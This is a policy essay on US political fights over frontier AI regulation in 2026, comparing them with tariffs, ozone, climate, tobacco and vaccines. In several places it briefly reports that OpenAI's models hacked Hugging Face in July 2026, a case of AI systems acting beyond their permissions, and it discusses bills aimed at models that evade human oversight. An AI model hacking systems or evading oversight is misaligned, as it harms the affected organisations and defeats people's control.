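In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge in public attention.

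Researchers had been giving estimates like Hubinger's for years, with far less effect. Coxon's resignation probably got more attention because it was news and because he gave up a job at one of the companies he was criticising. The resignation worked somewhat like a focusing event, although no visible harm had occurred. The Otago Daily Times' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* reports that members of Congress responded by calling for regulation.

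Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI race to slow down to avoid a catastrophe. Other prominent people in the industry also asked for restrictions. The Cambridge paper on the intelligence explosion came out two weeks later.

Trump replied on the Monday evening, days before he was due to host China's president, Xi Jinping. In posts quoted in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026), he wrote of "a sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, and told Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He mocked Amodei for posing as a "perfect little angel" and said his administration had already stopped people like Amodei from doing bad things.

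By Collins and Evans's standard, Trump was entitled to reject Amodei's warning, but not to treat a respectable alternative as treachery.

### Whether Trump meant it

Trump could have been defying Amodei, who runs one of the richest AI companies, to show voters that he did not serve the industry. But that would convince them only if they thought the industry wanted strict rules, and the same posts defended data centres, which the industry plainly wanted.

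Pandering to voters explains Trump's position less well, because he took the less popular side seven weeks before an election. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

Sincere disagreement is the simplest explanation. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, has long argued against new AI laws, and can't run for president again. The June letter to Anthropic doesn't contradict this, because Trump seems to object less to government power over AI than to a law governing how he uses that power. "We already have tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies," he wrote in September.

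Donations may also have influenced Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to the main group supporting Trump in 2025. We can't tell from Trump's posts whether he sincerely believes in AI or wants to please AI investors, because he would have written much the same posts either way. The June intervention against Anthropic suggests he doesn't simply do what AI companies want, though a rival company might not have minded it.

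By the autumn, AI safety had not become a party issue, though the posts could have made it one, as leaders' statements did with climate change. Pew found in 2025 that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Several Republican senators kept working on AI bills after Trump dismissed the warnings.

### Why Congress did not act before the midterms

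Two days after the posts, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that there was almost no chance Congress would pass an AI law before the November elections. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch" that the companies, not the government, would control. A single senator can block a bill under that procedure. Kennedy still thought it was the only realistic option, because a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably until the new Congress began.

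The most important talks were among the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, Senator Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. By mid-September they had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and they had not settled who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had scheduled a committee session on AI before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

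Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which the Senate had refused to do in 2025. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Republicans could not pass one alone. Democrats who expected to win the elections had reason to wait for a stronger position, and Republicans had just seen their president call the whole subject a conspiracy.

The researchers and executives who spoke out in September persuaded some senators that there was a problem, but no widely supported bill was ready. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill a year earlier that would make developers submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme. The Senate's leaders had not adopted it.

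Some senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, so the kind of slowdown Amodei wanted might need such an exemption, at least if companies arranged it themselves.

### What the AI industry's money bought

Super PACs are groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the big donors belonged to one of two camps:

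| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| New York primary | Spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Spent about $15 million for him |

Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters liked the RAISE Act. Other legislators probably learned that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, but also that groups on the other side might spend even more to defend them.

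In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either camp supported in close races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

That claim goes too far, because voters were unhappy about the economy and many Republicans without AI money lost too. The results do show that the money could not protect its candidates in a bad year. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that super PACs from the two industries together spent $250 million. Their candidates won all the safe races, but most of the money spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. White thinks that cryptocurrency groups get much of their influence from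 lawmakers' fear of them, and that lawmakers will now fear them less. The same could be true of the AI groups. Leading the Future, which started with about $100 million, finished the elections with just over $20 million.

### Power bills, jobs and catastrophe

On the same day, voters in 10 states went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures restricting their construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B. None of these objections depends on believing that an AI system might escape human control.

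*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped several Democrats win. But *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) points out that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. An AP-NORC poll in October found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. Respondents could have given that answer because they feared extinction, feared losing a job, or disliked fake videos.

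The difference matters because these worries call for different laws. A state can make data centres pay for their own power lines without learning what the models can do. Retraining workers does nothing to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, and a law that requires safety tests won't lower anyone's electricity bill. A politician can therefore respond sincerely to the November votes without addressing frontier AI safety.

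The two kinds of concern may still reinforce each other. Voters who distrust AI companies over power bills are unlikely to punish a legislator for regulating them. If enough towns refuse data centres, companies will also have less computing power, which would slow AI development whatever the voters' reasons. But companies can often build in another town or country, and a slower company doesn't necessarily test its models better.

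Advocates who cite the data-centre votes as support for their own safety proposals are making much the same mistake as campaigners who cite the 97% climate figure for claims it doesn't cover, because the voters weren't asked about testing frontier models.

### What Congress could pass next

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They can then choose which bills get a vote, but they will need some Republican support in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

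The most detailed proposal is a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It would apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as California's SB 53. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), these developers would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies that break the safety rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

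The Senate negotiators were considering a stronger proposal, which would legally require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The governors of California and New York had each rejected that kind of power to block releases. It is unclear how much of the proposal would survive in a final bill, since the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. Members of Congress have also been working on a revised FRONTIER Act and an outline for a SAFE AI Act.

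The hardest dispute is still over preemption. For three years, Obernolte and Trahan's draft would block state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Federal rules, which state attorneys general could enforce, would override the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said this would turn a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

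Their objection is strong against a federal law that only requires what California already requires. It is weaker against the Senate proposal, because no state can currently block a dangerous model. The White House and Leading the Future want preemption more than anything else, so Democrats could ask for a lot in return. But they would be trading existing state laws for powers that the Trump administration would have to enforce, and a hostile official can leave such powers unused. An expiry date like the one in the House draft would limit the damage if that happened.

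Congress is closer to passing another kind of AI legislation, controls on chip exports. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last that leaders needed to add three bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), one would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others as powerful; another would require exporters to track where advanced chips end up; and the third would restrict sales of the machines that make them.

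In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to keep a similar measure out of the defence bill. A year later both parties were ready to impose the cost on Nvidia, one of the world's richest companies. These bills would make it harder for China to build advanced AI but would not require any American company to test a model.

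## What separates the cases and where AI falls

Frontier AI has something in common with each of the five historical cases but doesn't closely match any of them.

| | What experts agreed on | Who would pay | What a politician could gain by defying them | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Facts and policy, almost unanimously | Protected firms and their workers | Votes in protected areas | Congress, then mostly presidents | Lower tariffs for decades, steep rises since 2018 |
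| Ozone | CFCs could destroy ozone, but not how much | A few chemical companies | Very little | Governments, by treaty | Near-total phase-out |
| Climate | The cause of warming, and carbon pricing | Fuel companies and most households | Votes from drivers and fossil-fuel regions | Legislatures, agencies and courts | A lasting carbon price in Europe, none nationally in the US |
| Tobacco | Smoking causes cancer | Tobacco companies and smokers | Tax revenue and smokers' goodwill | Legislatures, cities and courts | Strict control after about 50 years |
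| Vaccines | The main childhood vaccines are safe and worthwhile | Taxpayers and insured people, thinly | Support from a small, committed movement | A committee the health secretary appoints | About 60 years of compliance, then upheaval |
| Frontier AI | Serious harm is possible, and some oversight would help | A few developers and their investors | Industry money and an image of beating China | Presidents, legislatures and the EU | Disclosure laws in two states, testing duties in the EU |

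### How long the first rule took

| | Starting point | First binding rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Economists' petition, 1930 | American law letting presidents cut tariffs, 1934 | 4 years |
| Ozone | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | American ban on most CFC spray cans, 1978 | 4 years |
| Climate | US National Academy of Sciences report, 1979 | Finland's carbon tax, 1990 | 11 years |
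| Tobacco | Studies of lung cancer patients, 1950 | British ban on television advertising, 1965 | 15 years |
| Vaccines | First measles vaccine, 1963 | School requirements in every American state, about 1980 | 17 years |
| Frontier AI | Joint statement on extinction, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 1 year |

These delays depend heavily on the choice of dates. Economists had argued against tariffs since Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, so counting from then makes the trade delay 158 years instead of four. International rules took longer than national ones: 13 years for ozone, 18 for climate (the Kyoto Protocol) and 53 for tobacco.

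For AI, experts don't agree on when the evidence became strong, or whether it has. Someone who saw no strong evidence until OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would say the EU acted two years early.

First rules also tend to be weak. The ban on CFC spray cans did not cover refrigerators, and Congress took 59 years to give a federal agency broad authority over cigarettes. The short delay before the first AI rules is therefore weak evidence of when adequate rules will arrive. A government can undo a rule much faster than experts can get it adopted. Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee less than four months after the Senate confirmed him.

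### What five cases can show

Five cases are too few to measure how much any one condition matters. They are also famous partly because the results were dramatic. A fairer sample would include warnings that governments quietly accepted and warnings that turned out to be wrong.

The possible causes also occur together. The ozone treaty had few payers, workable substitutes, a frightening discovery and support from both American parties, so nobody can tell which of these it needed. But a single case can disprove a claim that a condition is sufficient or necessary for expert consensus to shape policy.

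### Agreement, payers and substitutes

Near-unanimity among experts probably helped with vaccines, but it hasn't been enough to prevent tariffs, and governments acted to protect the ozone layer without it. Disagreement among AI experts about the size of the danger is therefore less of a handicap than it looks. It does hurt them when they propose a particular remedy, because politicians who want to refuse it can find respectable experts on the other side, as Newsom did in 2024.

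Ozone regulation was helped by the fact that its costs fell on only a few companies. The costs of tobacco regulation also fell on a few companies, but they fought it for half a century. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while cigarettes were most of what the tobacco companies sold. A small group of companies seems to give in more easily when it can survive the regulation.

Frontier AI also has few developers. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models much as tobacco companies depended on cigarettes, although Google and Microsoft have other large businesses. How hard these companies resist a rule will probably depend on what it requires. They can afford to test a model before releasing it, but a ban on building stronger models would threaten the profits their investors expect.

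Substitutes made the 1978 ban on CFC spray cans easy. But cities restricted indoor smoking when smokers had no good substitute for a cigarette, and Congress cut support for wind and solar power when both were widely available.

Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Statement* (2026) that AI companies could build controllable tools for science and medicine instead of racing to replace people. Those tools might satisfy many customers, but they would not satisfy a company or government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, because it would not accept a weaker system in place of the most capable one.

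Rivalry with China makes this worse. The ozone treaty bound DuPont's European competitors, but American AI companies have no assurance that Chinese companies would be bound by the same rules. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were still split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. In an earlier Change Research survey, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead. Opinion on this trade-off may well depend on how pollsters describe it.

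### When a visible harm changes the law

The ozone hole seems to have made governments more willing to act, since they agreed on limits two years after its discovery. Measles is a counterexample, because the administration shortened the list of recommended vaccines just after a year of large outbreaks.

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether natural disasters prompt reform. They used reports in which 85 governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 kinds of preparation, such as early warning systems. If disasters prompt reform, countries that had suffered unusually many or unusually severe ones between 2007 and 2011 should have improved most over the next four years.

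Most countries improved, but those with worse disasters improved no more than the others, and possibly slightly less. Chile and Japan both had far more disaster deaths than usual, but Chile's average score then rose by 0.85 points while Japan's barely changed.

Governments scored themselves, and preparing for floods is different from regulating an industry. But the possible explanations could apply to AI too. Recovering from a disaster can use up money and attention. A disaster can also start an argument about blame, or lead officials to restore what existed before. Nohrstedt says in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) that researchers need to understand the political aftermath, when people start to question decision makers and their preparations.

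The Hugging Face hack is the closest AI has come to such an event. In September, the United Nations' scientific panel responded by warning that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, as Aguirre recounts. A day later, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. By early December, the hack had led to declarations and requests for information, but apparently no new binding rule.

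A hack that hurts a technology company is easier to ignore than one that shuts down a hospital. An AI accident that killed people would get much more attention, but legislators would still have to agree on which missing rule had allowed it.

### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Party conflict is one obstacle to acting on expert consensus, but not the only one. The US Senate approved the ozone treaty unanimously, while climate policy stalled there once the parties had taken sides. But British ministers who accepted the evidence on smoking still delayed action for years, even without any real party dispute.

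Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied why American states at first passed AI laws with bipartisan support. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and followed bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Nobody had yet settled what kind of problem AI was, company lobbying was scattered, and legislators in both parties were willing to listen to academics about the risks.

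Jacobson and colleagues found four things that can bring out party divisions: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who argues for it, and which existing policy area it falls under. A bill on police software, for example, may get drawn into an old dispute about policing. They think opportunities for cooperation have been shrinking as lobbying becomes better organised and mild proposals give way to stronger ones. Only about 2% of the legislators they invited answered the survey, but the case studies are consistent with its results.

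By late 2026, neither party had a consistent advantage with voters on AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and few thought either party was better at handling AI. A New York Times/Siena poll that September put Republicans ahead on AI by 42% to 40%, Rothschild (2026) reports in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that being on the left or right only weakly predicted what kind of AI regulation people wanted.

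There are signs of a partisan divide, though, mostly over AI companies and the economy. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people's beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow political lines. In *AIPolitics 19*, the commentator Kyle Saunders expects AI to become a partisan issue in the same way as trade and immigration. If he is right, voters' views on jobs could make safety rules a partisan issue, even if nobody changes their mind about safety.

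### What scientists lose by taking sides

Experts can make this worse. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang (2023) randomly assigned half of 4,260 Americans to read a summary of the endorsement and the other half to read about the journal's new visual design, and later published the results as *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*.

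Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 20th percentile. When offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s, compared with about 23% of those who had seen the endorsement. The endorsement also reduced their trust in American scientists in general, but by much less.

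Biden supporters trusted the journal only slightly more, and the message did not noticeably change views of either candidate. Trust fell most among Trump supporters who had not expected an endorsement, so they seem to have learned something new about the journal. The experiment measured reactions only once, so the loss of trust may have faded.

Zhang contrasts this with an earlier experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. AI researchers can therefore probably testify for a bill without losing much credibility, but endorsing a candidate is much riskier. Some of them work for Anthropic, which funds a network of super PACs. The network has an arm for each party, which may help, but voters can't be expected to distinguish carefully between a company's scientists and its campaign money.

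### Delegation and measures ready to use

Delegation worked for ozone because treaty members could follow expert advice and tighten limits without going back to their parliaments. It failed to protect vaccine policy because one politician could replace the experts. Success seems to depend on who can dismiss the people with the delegated power and whether those people can do more than advise.

By that standard, AI's position is mixed. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model's sale, but it answers to the European Commission, whose members worry about falling behind America. Britain's testing institute has expert staff but no legal right to see a model. US officials showed in June 2026 that they could withdraw a model quickly, but their power to do so depends on the president's wishes.

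Having a measure ready also helps only sometimes. It helped with ozone, because governments had just signed a framework treaty they could add limits to when the ozone hole appeared. British doctors had seven sensible measures against smoking ready in 1962, but governments took decades to adopt them all. For AI, Congress could copy California's disclosure rules almost immediately, but it has no widely supported plan for keeping a dangerous model off the market. Forecasters give even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict a model's initial release by 2030.

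### A climate-style panel or a treaty for AI

Several proposals would create an AI counterpart to the IPCC, which climate scientists have had since 1988. Bommasani wants AI researchers to borrow the IPCC's procedures. Under those procedures, governments and organisations nominate experts, who discuss the evidence until they agree instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and can set out rival interpretations in the report.

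Such a panel would mostly help experts reach near-unanimity, which has poorly predicted what governments do. The IPCC has also published only six full reports in 37 years, while frontier AI changes within months. The ozone panels look like a better model, because treaty members could use the panels' findings to tighten limits. The United Nations' panel on AI has no such treaty. In 2025, Bommasani doubted that it would have much of a role, given Trump's hostility.

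Others want a treaty first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to verify compliance. Aguirre asks every country to license AI systems, stop companies from developing AI that improves itself, and close its markets to companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

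Market exclusion resembles the trade restrictions that helped make the ozone treaty work. It could put real pressure on a company that needs European customers, but it would have little effect on a government that wants advanced AI for its own military, because that government isn't trying to sell it.

Verification would have to make up for a lack of trust. Far fewer Americans trust China to regulate AI effectively than trust the EU, and they are divided even about their own country, according to the Pew Research Center (2025). Some critics also dispute the priority given to existential risk. A 2025 Brookings article argued that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, while still trying to understand the existential ones.

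A less ambitious agreement is more likely to succeed. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for better disclosure of incidents and common standards for testing models. Neither would require a country to slow its AI development, so governments could agree to them without trusting one another very much.

### Why attacking AI companies may not make AI safer

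Public distrust of AI companies should help the experts. In the reversed signalling example, politicians captured by an industry lose 4 by supporting the experts' policy and gain only 3 from re-election, so only honest politicians support it. Voters who re-elect those supporters get honest politicians as well as the better policy.

But voters would learn just as much about a politician's honesty from support for any other measure that hurt the industry equally. If captured politicians would also lose 4 by supporting a limit on data centres, supporting it proves honesty just as well as supporting safety tests does. An honest politician who needs votes will then choose whichever measure voters notice more, and that may be the data centre limit, because it concerns their electricity bills.

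The measures experts agree on most may even be worse signals of a politician's independence. The leading companies already allow some outside testing, and Anthropic endorsed California's disclosure law. Suppose captured politicians lose only 1 by supporting such a law. They still come out ahead by 3 − 1 = 2, so they support it too, and voters can't tell who is honest. A politician who wants to look independent does better by supporting a measure the companies strongly oppose, whether or not it makes frontier models safer.

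This inference comes from a simple example, but it fits the 2026 elections, in which most of the AI and cryptocurrency money spent on close races went to losing candidates. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Franzen (2026) points out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the new Democratic majorities can also use investigations to challenge the administration. Hearings would let them confront AI executives on television without settling what a safety law should require.

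Voters have several different worries about AI. They are about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but respondents worried much more about people using AI to do harm.

In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so voters do not oppose what the experts want. The difficulty is getting politicians to prioritise these standards. Safety advocates might do better by tying them to something voters already demand. For example, governments could let a company build a large data centre only if outsiders have tested the models it will run there.
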